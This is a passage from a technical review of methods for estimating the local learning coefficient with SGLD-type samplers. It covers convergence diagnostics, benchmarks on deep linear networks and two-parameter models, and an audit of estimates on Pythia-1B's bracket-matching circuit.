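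over all pairs of draws and takes the square root. The discrepancy is the sum of these square roots over the weights. (Nemeth and Fearnhead print plus signs before the two middle terms, which would be correct if U were the log-density rather than its negative.) The choice of kernel matters because with three or more dimensions, some common kernels, including the Gaussian, can fail to detect that a chain has not converged. They recommend (c² + ‖w − w′‖²)^b, with c above 0 and b between −1 and 0.

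The method needs a gradient at every draw and a calculation for every pair of draws. Lau and colleagues kept 300 draws from each ResNet18 chain. Computing full gradients over the 50,000 training images for those draws would take as much computation as about 7,300 minibatch gradients, while the chain itself used 3,000. Unbiased minibatch gradients can replace the full ones, but they make the result noisier.

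Margossian and colleagues warn that methods based on Stein's identity may not scale well to high dimensions. The recommended kernel shows one reason. If ResNet18 is flat in most directions and γ = 1, two independent draws are about 4,700 units apart. With c = 1 and b = −½, the kernel equals 1 for a draw paired with itself and about 1/4,700 for two different draws. The 300 self-pairs then have about 16 times the total weight of the 89,700 other pairs, so the score mostly measures the size of the gradients, which is smallest for a chain that never leaves the minimum. This may be why the discrepancy favoured the smallest step size in the matrix factorization experiment described earlier. Making c much larger than 4,700 removes the imbalance, but the kernel is then nearly the same for every pair. The score then mainly tests whether the average gradient is zero, and a chain with the right centre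 but the wrong spread would pass that test.

A simpler check keeps only the function g(w) = w for each weight. Adding up the identity over all d weights gives

⟨ (w − w*) · ∇U(w) ⟩ = d.

This also holds for degenerate losses, as long as the gradient includes the pull toward w*. The check adds almost no computation, because the minibatch gradient from each SGLD step can be used in place of ∇U. In the example with 100,000 flat directions, the average would be about 10,500 instead of 110,000, a failure that the R-hat of 1.008 did not reveal. But the check counts every weight equally, including those that hardly affect the loss, and a spread that is too large in some directions can cancel one that is too small in others. Calculating the average separately for each layer, where it should equal the number of weights in the layer, makes such cancellation less likely.

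### R-hat on networks sampled without minibatches

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports the most computationally intensive test of R-hat on neural networks. The test eliminated minibatch error by computing every gradient on the full training set, spread over 512 of Google's TPU processors. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the weights a velocity, simulates their motion over many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the result. For a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, each draw took 70,248 gradient steps, and the whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. Three chains started from different random points and sampled from the whole posterior, without a pull toward trained weights.

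R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on a collection of film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. They found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but noted that no diagnostic can rule out an undiscovered region that contains most of the probability.

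Statisticians debated the result in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on the forum of the statistical software Stan. One objection was that an R-hat threshold of 1.1 is much looser than the 1.01 of Vehtari and colleagues. Another was that weights with no influence on the output follow the prior in every chain, so their R-hat is low. Matthew Hoffman, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that R-hat is "just a screen". He pointed out that randomly swapping equivalent units in the network would lower R-hat for the weights without changing any prediction, and doubted that anyone had yet drawn an unbiased sample from such a posterior.

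The HMC draws were also used as a reference for SGLD. One HMC chain predicted the same class as the other two combined for 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images. SGLD agreed with HMC on 91.5%, as did an ensemble of 50 networks trained separately without sampling. Most of this difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone, which was 89.3% for SGLD and 89.6% for HMC. In general, accuracy and likelihood are weak tests of a sampler. When Izmailov and colleagues omitted the accept-reject test and made the steps ten times longer, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 22%, but the log-likelihood of the test data hardly changed.

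Later work moved away from exact acceptance tests, which require shorter steps for larger networks. The sampler of Sommer and colleagues accepts every move and adjusts the step size until the variance of the energy error per weight reaches a chosen level. Rejections would correct for this error, so controlling its variance limits discretization bias without having to shorten the steps as networks grow.

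### Changing the step size and the minibatch

The most direct way to look for sampler bias is to change the settings that cause it. If the bias is proportional to the step size ε, halving ε removes half of the bias, so the change in the estimate is about as large as the bias that remains. In the 28% example, the change is 0.071 and the remaining bias is 0.070. The change is evidence of bias only if it is larger than its standard error.

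When ε is halved, the number of steps has to double so that both runs cover the same simulated time. In the three-group example with γ = 1 and exact gradients, a run of 3,000 steps gives an estimate of 608. Halving ε and keeping 3,000 steps lowers the estimate to 476, which looks like a large step-size bias but is due only to the shorter simulated time. With 6,000 steps, the estimate is again about 608, because the step-size bias in this example is only about 1. The perfect sampler gives 959, so both runs are too short, and step-halving doesn't detect this. Doubling the number of steps at a fixed ε tests for it.

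R-hat can detect the bias if the chains have different step sizes. For a thousand directions like the one in the 28% example, two long chains at ε would give about 641 and two at ε/2 would give about 570. R-hat for the four chains would be about 1.8. With only one such direction, R-hat would stay close to 1, because the difference between the chains would be small compared with the spread of the draws.

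Changing the minibatch size instead isolates the minibatch part of the bias. In the 28% example, doubling the minibatch size lowers the contribution from 0.641 to 0.577. The inverse temperature nβ must stay fixed during this test, so it can't depend on the minibatch size as it did in Hoogland and colleagues' work.

### Acceptance probabilities and exact samplers

Lau and colleagues recommend tuning the step size with MALA's acceptance probability. They don't reject any moves. For about one step in twenty, they calculate the probability that MALA would have accepted the move from w to w′:

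min( 1, p(w′)q(w|w′) / (p(w)q(w′|w)) ).

Here p is the target density and q(w′|w) is the density of a Langevin step from w to w′. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their appendix accidentally reverses the advice for values outside this range. The step should be shortened when the average is too low and lengthened when it is too high. The step size in their formula for q is half of SGLD's ε.

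The acceptance probability check works reasonably well for discretization error. With exact gradients and 11 million settled directions of equal curvature, an acceptance probability of 0.9 corresponds to an LLC estimate only about 0.1% too high. When Lau and colleagues used the same settings for many networks of similar size, the average acceptance probability varied widely between networks, and they treated low values as a sign of unreliable estimates.

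The acceptance probability barely responds to minibatch error. In the example where the estimate for one direction is 28% too high, it is above 0.99 even when calculated with the full loss and gradient. A researcher aiming for 0.9 to 0.95 would lengthen the steps and make the bias worse. With a thousand such directions, the probability is about 0.9, which looks acceptable, but the estimate is 641 instead of 500.

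On a small network, one can check SGLD's estimates against MALA's. Lau and colleagues did this for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD used minibatches of 32, and both samplers used γ = 1 and a step size of 10⁻⁵. The two samplers' LLC estimates agreed at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy for SGLD. A network with the true weights w* generated the labels without noise, so every example fits perfectly at w* and the minibatch error there is zero. With noisy labels, the result could differ greatly. In a direction where the curvature and the gradient variance are both 1, the formula for a quadratic loss gives a contribution about seven times too large at 100,000 examples. The comparison also can't reveal errors that both samplers share, such as those from chains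 that are too short.

The table lists which errors each check can reveal. None of the checks measures the difference between λ_ideal and λ, which requires a network whose λ is known. Detecting an error in the starting loss requires the separate full-data evaluation described in the previous section.

| Check | Chains not settled | Random error | Step-size bias | Minibatch bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
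| R-hat, all chains from w* | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| R-hat, starts that differ in the measured quantity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nested R-hat, several starting points | Yes | No | No | No |
| ESS and MCSE | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kernel Stein discrepancy | In few dimensions | In few dimensions | In few dimensions | In few dimensions |
| Average of (w − w*) · ∇U compared with d | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
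| Half the step size, twice the steps | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larger minibatches, same nβ | No | No | No | Yes |
| MALA acceptance probability | No | No | Yes | Barely |
| Exact Metropolis sampler on a small network | Only if it runs longer | No | Yes | Yes |

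## Tests on models whose geometry is known exactly

Comparing an estimate with the true LLC, λ, requires a model for which mathematicians have worked out λ exactly. Few such models exist, and most of the evidence comes from deep linear networks.

### Why exact values are rare

The general method for finding an LLC is to change coordinates until the excess loss becomes a product of powers. For K = u² + v², the substitution u = s, v = st gives K = s²(1 + t²), and the area element du dv becomes |s| ds dt. If the new coordinates turn K into a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume element into a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j), apart from factors that are never zero, then

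λ = min over j of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

Here k = 1 and h = 1 for the coordinate s, so λ = 1, which matches the first table in this report. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them for a function of many variables is usually impractical. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, no other exact method is known, so each solvable family of models has needed its own derivation.

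### Aoyagi's formula

Suppose a deep linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_N and layer widths d₀, …, d_N has to learn a matrix B of rank r. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi derived the network's global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all parameter settings that reproduce B exactly.

Let Δ_i = d_i − r. The formula uses a set Σ of the layers with the smallest Δ_i. If Σ has ℓ + 1 members and their Δ_i add up to S, the conditions are that

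- every Δ_i in Σ is smaller than every Δ_i outside it;
- S is at least ℓ times the largest Δ_i in Σ;
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest Δ_i outside Σ.

With P for the sum of the products Δ_iΔ_j over all pairs in Σ, and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up,

λ = ½[r(d₀ + d_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P.

(Hitchcock and Hoogland print "largest" instead of "smallest" in the third condition, which can admit a second set with a different λ. It makes no difference to their experiments, where all the widths are equal and Σ contains every layer.)

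A small example is a network with two layers of width 2 that has to learn the zero function, so r = 0. All three Δ_i are 2, so S = 6, ℓ = 2, a = 2 and P = 12. The first two terms are zero, the third is −36/8 and the last is 6, which gives λ = 3/2. The network has eight parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 4.

This is the LLC only at the most degenerate solutions. Lehalleur and Rimányi analysed the rest of the solution set in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024). The solution set is a union of pieces, which can be identified from the ranks of the matrices and of their partial products. A piece's codimension is the number of independent conditions that define it, and the LLC at a solution is half the smallest codimension among the pieces that pass through it. In the small case there are three pieces: W₁ = 0, W₂ = 0, and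 pairs of matrices, each of rank at most 1, whose product is zero.

| Solution | Pieces through it | Smallest codimension | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ = identity, W₂ = 0 | W₂ = 0 | 4 | 2 |
| W₁ and W₂ of rank 1, product 0 | Rank-1 pairs | 3 | 3/2 |
| W₁ = W₂ = 0 | All three | 3 | 3/2 |

One network with one task can therefore have different LLCs at different perfect solutions.

### The first validation up to 100 million parameters

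Lau and colleagues compared SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula for hundreds of randomly generated networks. They drew each network's depth, widths and matrix entries at random, and gave each matrix a 50% chance of being reduced to a random lower rank. The settings depended on the size class.

| Parameters | Hidden layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
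| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and minibatches of 500 in all runs, and kept the last 10% of the steps. They tuned the step size once for each size class, and some chains diverged. They report that the estimates matched the theoretical values up to the largest class, both at the true parameters and at parameters found by ordinary training.

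Furman and Lau (2024) give an earlier account of the same experiments in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They explain that the experiments were needed because the method had previously recovered known values only for toy models with two parameters.

However, the comparison value is the global coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the LLC at a randomly generated solution. Lau and colleagues say they don't expect the two to differ much but aren't certain. We can check this using the work of Lehalleur and Rimányi. The two are equal if every matrix has full rank but can differ if some have reduced rank.

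Suppose a network has two layers of width 100, with one matrix of rank 50 and the other invertible. Changing the rank-50 matrix can alter all 10,000 entries of the product independently, so the LLC is 5,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 4,687.5 for this network and 4,437.5 for a ten-layer network in which one matrix has rank 50 and the rest are invertible. An estimate that matched these comparison values exactly would be 6% too low for two layers and 11% too low for ten. The main plot has logarithmic axes that cover several orders of magnitude, so errors of this size would hardly show.

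Noise-free labels made this test easy for SGLD, as they did in the comparison with MALA. With noisy labels, a direction whose per-example gradients had variance 1 would have had a minibatch bias of about 5% at the settings for the two largest classes and 26% at the settings for 100,000 parameters.

### Five samplers on special and generic solutions

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the ambiguity in the comparison value by generating solutions whose exact LLC they could compute. They used two kinds:

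- **Special solutions** are the most degenerate ones, where Aoyagi's formula is exact. These came in four classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.
- **Generic solutions** have matrices of random ranks and are usually less degenerate. Finding their LLC means searching through the pieces of the solution set by integer optimization. The number of pieces grows so quickly that the experiments stopped at about 10,000 parameters.

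In both cases they started from matrices of zeros and ones and applied a random change of basis to each layer, which leaves the LLC unchanged.

They tested five samplers on 100 learning problems: plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, a variant based on the Adam optimizer that also averages recent gradients, and two samplers that give the weights a velocity, SGHMC and SGNHT. SGHMC has a fixed friction, while SGNHT adjusts its friction during the run, like the adaptive Langevin dynamics described earlier. Each estimate came from a single chain of 50,000 steps with the first 90% discarded, using γ = 1, a million examples and minibatches of 500.

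They recorded the relative error (λ − estimate)/λ, the share of runs that ended in NaN ("not a number", a sign of numerical failure), and the share of network pairs that the estimates ordered correctly.

**Step size.** For special solutions, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam variants were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of low average error and low spread. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

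An average error of zero at some step size is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Small steps make the estimate too low and large steps make it too high, so the two errors cancel at some step size in between, even if neither is small. A researcher who doesn't know λ can't calculate the error, and so can't use it to find that step size.

The RMSProp and Adam variants also ordered networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, including some that were too small to give accurate values. This is encouraging for researchers who only want to know whether an LLC rises or falls, but ordering two checkpoints of one network is much harder than ordering the networks in these tests, which differ enormously within each class. In the 10-million class, Aoyagi's formula gives values from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, and ranking the networks by width alone would order most pairs correctly.

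When its steps were too large, the RMSProp variant failed suddenly. Its loss spiked, and its estimates were orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider sudden failure an advantage because it's easy to notice. The Adam variant got worse gradually, and its loss traces didn't clearly show the decline.

### Why degeneracy changes the errors

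The comparison between special and generic solutions used small networks and ran each sampler at the step size that had given the best average accuracy. All five samplers had a larger spread at special solutions. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic solutions but consistently low ones at special solutions, and larger steps mostly produced more numerical failures.

Short chains could explain this. Suppose we sample the eight-parameter network that has to learn the zero function, using unit-variance inputs, exact gradients, nβ of about 72,000 and ε = 2×10⁻⁸. We run 50,000 steps from each of two solutions and keep the last 10%. At W₁ = identity and W₂ = 0, the loss has curvature 2 in four directions. The chain relaxes along these in about 700 steps and gives the correct estimate, 2.0. At W₁ = W₂ = 0, all the curvatures are zero and the loss is quartic. The chain has to diffuse outward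 before the loss affects it, and by the end of the run the estimate is only about 0.4 instead of 1.5. A larger step would solve the problem here, but most special solutions also have sharp directions that limit the step size.

The RMSProp and Adam variants made the opposite error, systematically overestimating the LLC at generic solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland write in the main text that this doesn't appear to happen at special solutions, though their plot captions mention mild overestimation there too. They have no explanation. One possible explanation is that their pseudocode for both variants omits the correction term Γ, discussed in the section on step sizes. Omitting it can raise an LLC estimate.

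SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks, but the pseudocode for both has a puzzling extra factor of two in the noise variance. With friction set to 1, SGHMC becomes SGLD, and the extra factor would double the LLC estimate of a settled chain. Either the code that produced the results differs from the pseudocode, or choosing the most accurate step size compensated for the error.

The formula for the estimate takes the starting loss from a single minibatch. If the label noise had variance ½ per output, which would make the loss match the negative log-likelihood, this alone would give the estimate for a network of width 25 a random error of about 11,000, while the true LLC is at most 312.5. Since the reported estimates are accurate, either the labels must have been much less noisy or the code must measure the starting loss differently from the formula. If the labels were nearly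 noise-free, we also learn little about minibatch bias from this benchmark.

### An attention head with no known answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a four-layer attention-only transformer to see whether the ranking of samplers held outside linear networks. They estimated the LLC of individual heads during training, using plain SGLD and the RMSProp variant at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³. They plotted the results for one head.

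The RMSProp variant gave more consistent curves across step sizes and fewer spikes in the loss. When the steps were too large, it returned NaN, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible curve. Nobody knows the true LLC of this head, so the test measures only stability. Stable estimates can be inaccurate, as in the linear networks, where the RMSProp variant's estimates at generic solutions had a small spread but were too high.

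### Exact values for two-parameter models

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact LLC at the origin for any polynomial loss in two variables with rational coefficients. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point, adds everything above and to the right of those points, and takes the convex hull. In suitable coordinates, the LLC is λ = 1/δ, where (δ, δ) is the point at which the diagonal enters this region. For u²v⁴, the only point is (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and λ = 1/4.

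This rule fails in unsuitable coordinates. It gives 1 for the loss (u + v)², but substituting s = u + v turns the loss into s², for which the rule gives the correct value of 1/2. The algorithm finds such substitutions automatically, and the paper proves a limit on how many it needs.

The test models were small networks whose activation function squared its input or raised it to the third or fourth power. Every layer used the same 2×2 matrix, whose entries depended on two parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran SGLD with Timaeus' library, using five chains of length 10,000, ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1. The table shows the results for squaring.

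| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD's estimates were too low in every case where it returned a number, and it returned NaN for the three largest models with the higher powers. For one layer, SGLD took 461 seconds and the exact method took 0.05 seconds, although they ran on different hardware.

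These errors are large for a problem with only two parameters, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used the same settings for all the models. These settings didn't suit the deeper models. With five layers, the loss has degree 62 in the matrix entries. A one-weight loss of u⁶² stays negligible until |u| reaches about 0.8 or 0.9, but 10,000 steps of this size typically take a chain only about 0.3 from its start, so it usually doesn't reach the region where the loss rises. Longer chains would help, but even a perfect sampler at γ = 1 would give an estimate more than a fifth too low for u⁶², because the pull toward the centre matters at that distance.

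*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses even simpler models, u² and u²v², to separate errors in measuring the loss from errors in the chain's movement. It keeps the gradients exact but adds a hidden constant and random noise to every recorded loss.

### How far the results carry to nonlinear networks

The linear benchmarks show that SGLD and its variants can recover the LLC in spaces of up to 100 million dimensions, even though no convergence theorem covers these networks. This is evidence that high dimension alone doesn't make the method fail. However, deep linear networks lack several of the difficulties of trained nonlinear networks.

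The main one is the spread of curvatures. At the solutions that Hitchcock and Hoogland generated, with unit-variance inputs, every nonzero curvature is at least 0.037, about 2,600 times the threshold γ/nβ of about 0.000014. A perfect sampler would therefore count almost every curved direction fully, so the benchmark hardly tests the difference between λ_ideal and λ that comes from weakly curved directions. No one has demonstrated such a gap in trained networks, and many of their eigenvalues lie close to zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied γ for a single trained model and found that the estimate followed a log-linear relationship with γ at several step sizes, with no sign of a plateau.

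Linear networks also have a restricted kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the LLC of a deep linear network always equals half the local codimension, which in general is only an upper bound. For u²v⁴, half the codimension is 1/2 and the LLC at the origin is 1/4. The largest errors in the two-parameter tests occurred on losses like this.

Even when λ is unknown for a nonlinear network, one can test whether estimates of it stay constant under changes that leave λ the same. Furman and Lau rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network in opposite directions, which changes the weights but not the function. The LLC estimate stayed constant as the scale factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they had set a preconditioner by hand to compensate for the rescaling, which made the sampling problem nearly the same each time, so the result doesn't show that ordinary SGLD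 estimates are invariant.

Another option is to compare SGLD with a slower, more accurate sampler. *lambda_hat*, an open-source benchmark by danmackinlay, proposes doing this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on nonlinear networks of up to about 100,000 parameters. Its documentation explains how to run the comparison but reports no results. If both samplers use the same nβ and γ, the comparison would measure the sampler bias and finite-run error that linear networks may understate, but not the difference between λ_ideal and λ.

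Furman and Lau consider an answer about that difference "out of reach" for nonlinear networks without substantial new mathematics. Two recent papers provide some of that mathematics. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds that could reveal when estimates are too high. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives exact LLCs at certain solutions where the unused columns of two weight matrices are zero, and suggests running the SGLD estimator at those solutions as future work.

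Until someone runs such tests, the benchmarks are better evidence for which sampler to use than for the accuracy of its estimates. They favour RMSProp preconditioning in large networks because it tolerates a wider range of step sizes and its failures are easy to see, and the attention head showed the same pattern. They don't establish an error margin for the estimated LLC of a trained transformer.

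## A test on a billion-parameter language model

Nobody knows the exact LLC of any part of a trained language model, so a test on one needs other points of reference. In a study published in November 2026, Ji and colleagues used three: experiments showing which parts of a model do a particular job, samples of each part's neighbourhood drawn with an exact method, and direct measurements of its curvature. They also ran SGLD on the same model and recorded how far the chains travelled.

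### The model, the task and the circuit

The model is Pythia-1B, whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. It has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position in the text separately), for a total of 144 components. Each head has about 2.1 million parameters, and each MLP has about 33.6 million.

In the bracket-matching task, the model reads strings with four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, and is scored on predicting the next token wherever that token is a closing bracket. The final checkpoint ranks the correct token first at 59.5% of these positions. In 77% of its errors, it ranks an opening bracket first. An opening bracket would also be legal at 89% of the scored positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

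Ji and colleagues identified the circuit for this task without using geometry. They mainly used zero-ablation, which sets a component's output to zero and measures how much the predictions change. They assigned 26 components to five stages, from encoding the current token to writing the answer. On new strings, removing the directions that encode the currently open brackets from the outputs of eight early components reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

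They also defined a region around the trained weights in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. Inside it, the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix moves by more than half the typical (root-mean-square) size of its weights.

### Where the SGLD chains went

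The SGLD audit covered five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each of these 24 conditions. Each chain ran for 160 plain SGLD updates with γ = 100, using the optimizer from Timaeus' library. The lower inverse temperature, 636, is n/log n for the 5,475 scored positions. The table shows median displacements and divergences, and the full-model loss at the final checkpoint, where the loss before sampling was 1.38.

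| ε | nβ | Displacement, in typical weight sizes | Endpoints inside the region | KL divergence | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |

The injected noise accounts for these displacements. Each update adds independent noise of variance ε to every weight, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(εs) after s updates. After 160 updates, the standard deviation is 0.040 at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 0.126 at ε = 10⁻⁴. The pull toward w* reduces these figures to 0.038 and 0.090. Their ratio, 2.33, is almost exactly the ratio of the measured displacements. The typical weight in these conditions works out to about 0.013, so noise of 0.038 is about three times as large as a typical weight. Changing nβ did not change the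 median displacement.

Longer runs would not return the chains to the region. In a flat direction, γ = 100 allows an equilibrium spread of 0.1, nearly eight times the size of a typical weight, so even a perfect sampler would leave the region. Smaller steps would help only in short runs. With ε = 10⁻⁷, 160 updates would move each weight by 0.004, about a third of its typical size, but a long enough run would reach the same spread of 0.1.

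Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights to within 5% of their typical size requires γ of about 700,000. The typical size over all components and checkpoints is about 0.024, so the allowed spread is 0.0012, and γ is one over the square of that spread. They argue that at that strength the loss gradient is negligible and the chain samples only the localizing Gaussian. With γ = 1,000,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, all 48 endpoints stayed inside the region.

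The 5% limit is stricter than is needed to stay inside the region. When the weights of single components were drawn from Gaussians with a spread of 10% of typical size, every draw stayed inside for 88.5% of the component–checkpoint pairs examined. At 20%, the share was 52%. For a typical weight of 0.024, these spreads correspond to γ of about 170,000 and 42,000, still hundreds of times the value in the audit.

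Draws can leave the region and still be correct samples. At nβ = 636, an average excess loss of 0.02 corresponds to an LLC estimate of only 13, so if the ideal estimate for the whole model is in the thousands, correct draws must lie far outside the region. The audit shows that these draws don't describe small variations of the trained network, but it doesn't show whether they follow the localized posterior. 160 updates are too few to determine that, because a flat direction needs about 2,000 updates to relax at ε = 10⁻⁵.

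### Why the estimates were negative

At ε = 10⁻⁵, the median LLC estimate was −172 with nβ = 636 and −544 with nβ = 1,700. Dividing each estimate by nβ gives an average sampled loss about 0.3 below the starting loss in both cases. Across the settings, 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions gave negative estimates. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the full model and the MLPs diverged.

The chains were in effect training the model on the bracket strings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists this as a pitfall in choosing SGLD settings and associates it with weak localization, high nβ and small steps.

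The choice of task probably made the problem worse. Pythia-1B was trained to continue ordinary text, but this loss counts only the positions where a closing bracket comes next. A model can lower it by predicting fewer opening brackets, without getting better at matching them. The trained weights are therefore not a minimum of this loss, which is enough to make an estimate negative, as the section on perfect sampling explained. An LLC estimate on the model's original training data would leave SGLD less room to lower the loss, but the audit didn't include one.

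### A loss curve in disguise

Before the audit, Ji and colleagues had run SGLD on every component, every layer and the full model at all 154 checkpoints, for two versions of the task. The 49,588 estimates used nβ = 1.77 and values of γ between 0.012 and 0.1, which are too weak to affect runs this short. In the audited conditions, SGLD with these settings moved the weights by a median of 4.76 times their typical size.

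For the full model at the final checkpoint, the average sampled loss was 10.56. Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled models had lost nearly all of their ability. With the loss gradient switched off, the average sampled loss was 11.59.

If sampling raises the loss to about the same level at every checkpoint, the estimate is roughly nβ times the difference between that level and the starting loss. It then rises as the model improves, regardless of the geometry. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the starting loss in both versions of the task. The relationship was weaker after step 2,000, where assuming a constant sampled loss explained 18% of the variance in one version and 49% in the other.

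The single-component estimates were more informative. Ji and colleagues fitted a linear probe to measure how well the model's second-layer activations encode the distance to the last unclosed bracket. The median correlation between a component's SGLD estimate and the probe's accuracy over training was 0.75, or 0.60 after removing the overall time trend. None of their local measurements tracked the probe this well. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05, so the estimates followed the probe's slow trend but not the timing of its changes. Part of the association came from weight size, since the same noise disturbs small weights more. Controlling for weight size as well as the starting loss and time trend lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.46, and to 0.24 in the version with two bracket types.

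### The averaging window

The sweep averaged the loss over all updates, including the burn-in. To check how much this mattered, Ji and colleagues recalculated the estimates from 20,654 stored runs on single components, using only the last 60 of each run's 160 updates. In 90.5% of runs, the average loss was higher in the second half of those 60 updates than in the first half. If the chains had settled, this would happen in about 50% of runs.

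Computing the estimates from only the last 60 updates multiplied them by a median factor of 1.89, among those originally above 0.1. If the variance of the weights grew steadily, the factor would be 1.63 for a quadratic loss and about 2.02 for a quartic loss. The chains therefore seem to have reached distances from w* where the loss rises faster than its curvature at w* predicts.

The ranking of the components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions, but the absolute values depend on how long the chains run. The stable ranking is reassuring for a researcher who needs nothing more, although both versions come from the same chains and so share any error in which regions those chains sampled.

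### An exact sampler for comparison

For the final checkpoint, they also sampled each component with a Metropolis method. Each proposal shrinks the current displacement and adds Gaussian noise, in proportions that would sample the localizing Gaussian if there were no loss. The method then accepts or rejects the proposal using the loss on all the strings, so it has no step-size or minibatch bias. The loss is the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions, so the estimates can't be negative.

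The test used an inverse temperature of 1,000 and a Gaussian whose spread was 10% of each matrix's typical weight size. This spread corresponds to a localization strength of γ = 100 when weights are measured in units of their typical size, or about 170,000 for raw weights of typical size 0.024. The SGLD audit had the same nominal γ of 100 but a very different neighbourhood.

Four chains started from independent random draws. Each chain kept at least 512 states, and runs that needed more were extended. All 288 estimates, one on synthetic strings and one on natural text for each of 144 components, had an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS of at least 400. The table gives the rank correlation between these estimates and the effects of zero-ablation.

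| Units for the weights | Synthetic strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of each matrix | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Raw weights | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On synthetic strings, components that matter more for the task tend to have larger LLC estimates. In the first row, the correlation is positive within both the heads (0.51) and the MLPs (0.80). On natural text, the correlation within the heads was slightly negative. The natural-text result is weaker evidence because it used only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the synthetic strings, and because the circuit had been identified on synthetic strings.

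Depending on the coordinates, a researcher could report a correlation of 0.64 or 0.86 between geometry and causal importance from equally well-converged chains. The main difference between the versions is how much each matrix counts. The raw-weight version also used a different overall spread, a fixed 0.001 for every weight, but this probably matters little. In a separate check on 18 components, halving or doubling the spread or the temperature left the rankings almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.975.

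### Nearly the Fisher trace

The Hessian of the KL loss at w* is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changing the weights in each direction affects the predictions. With an inverse temperature of 1,000 and a spread of 0.1, the ratio nβ/γ is 10, and almost every direction lies below the threshold in the quadratic formula. The estimate should therefore be half this ratio times the trace of the Fisher matrix, or five times the trace.

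The rank correlation between the LLC estimates and the Fisher trace was 0.997 on synthetic strings and 0.999 on natural text. For the eight heads in the first layer, ten times half the trace adds up to 4.12 on the strings used for the training study, and the sampler's estimates add up to 4.14 on a similar set of strings. At this temperature, sampling therefore adds almost nothing to a standard curvature calculation with a few dozen random vectors.

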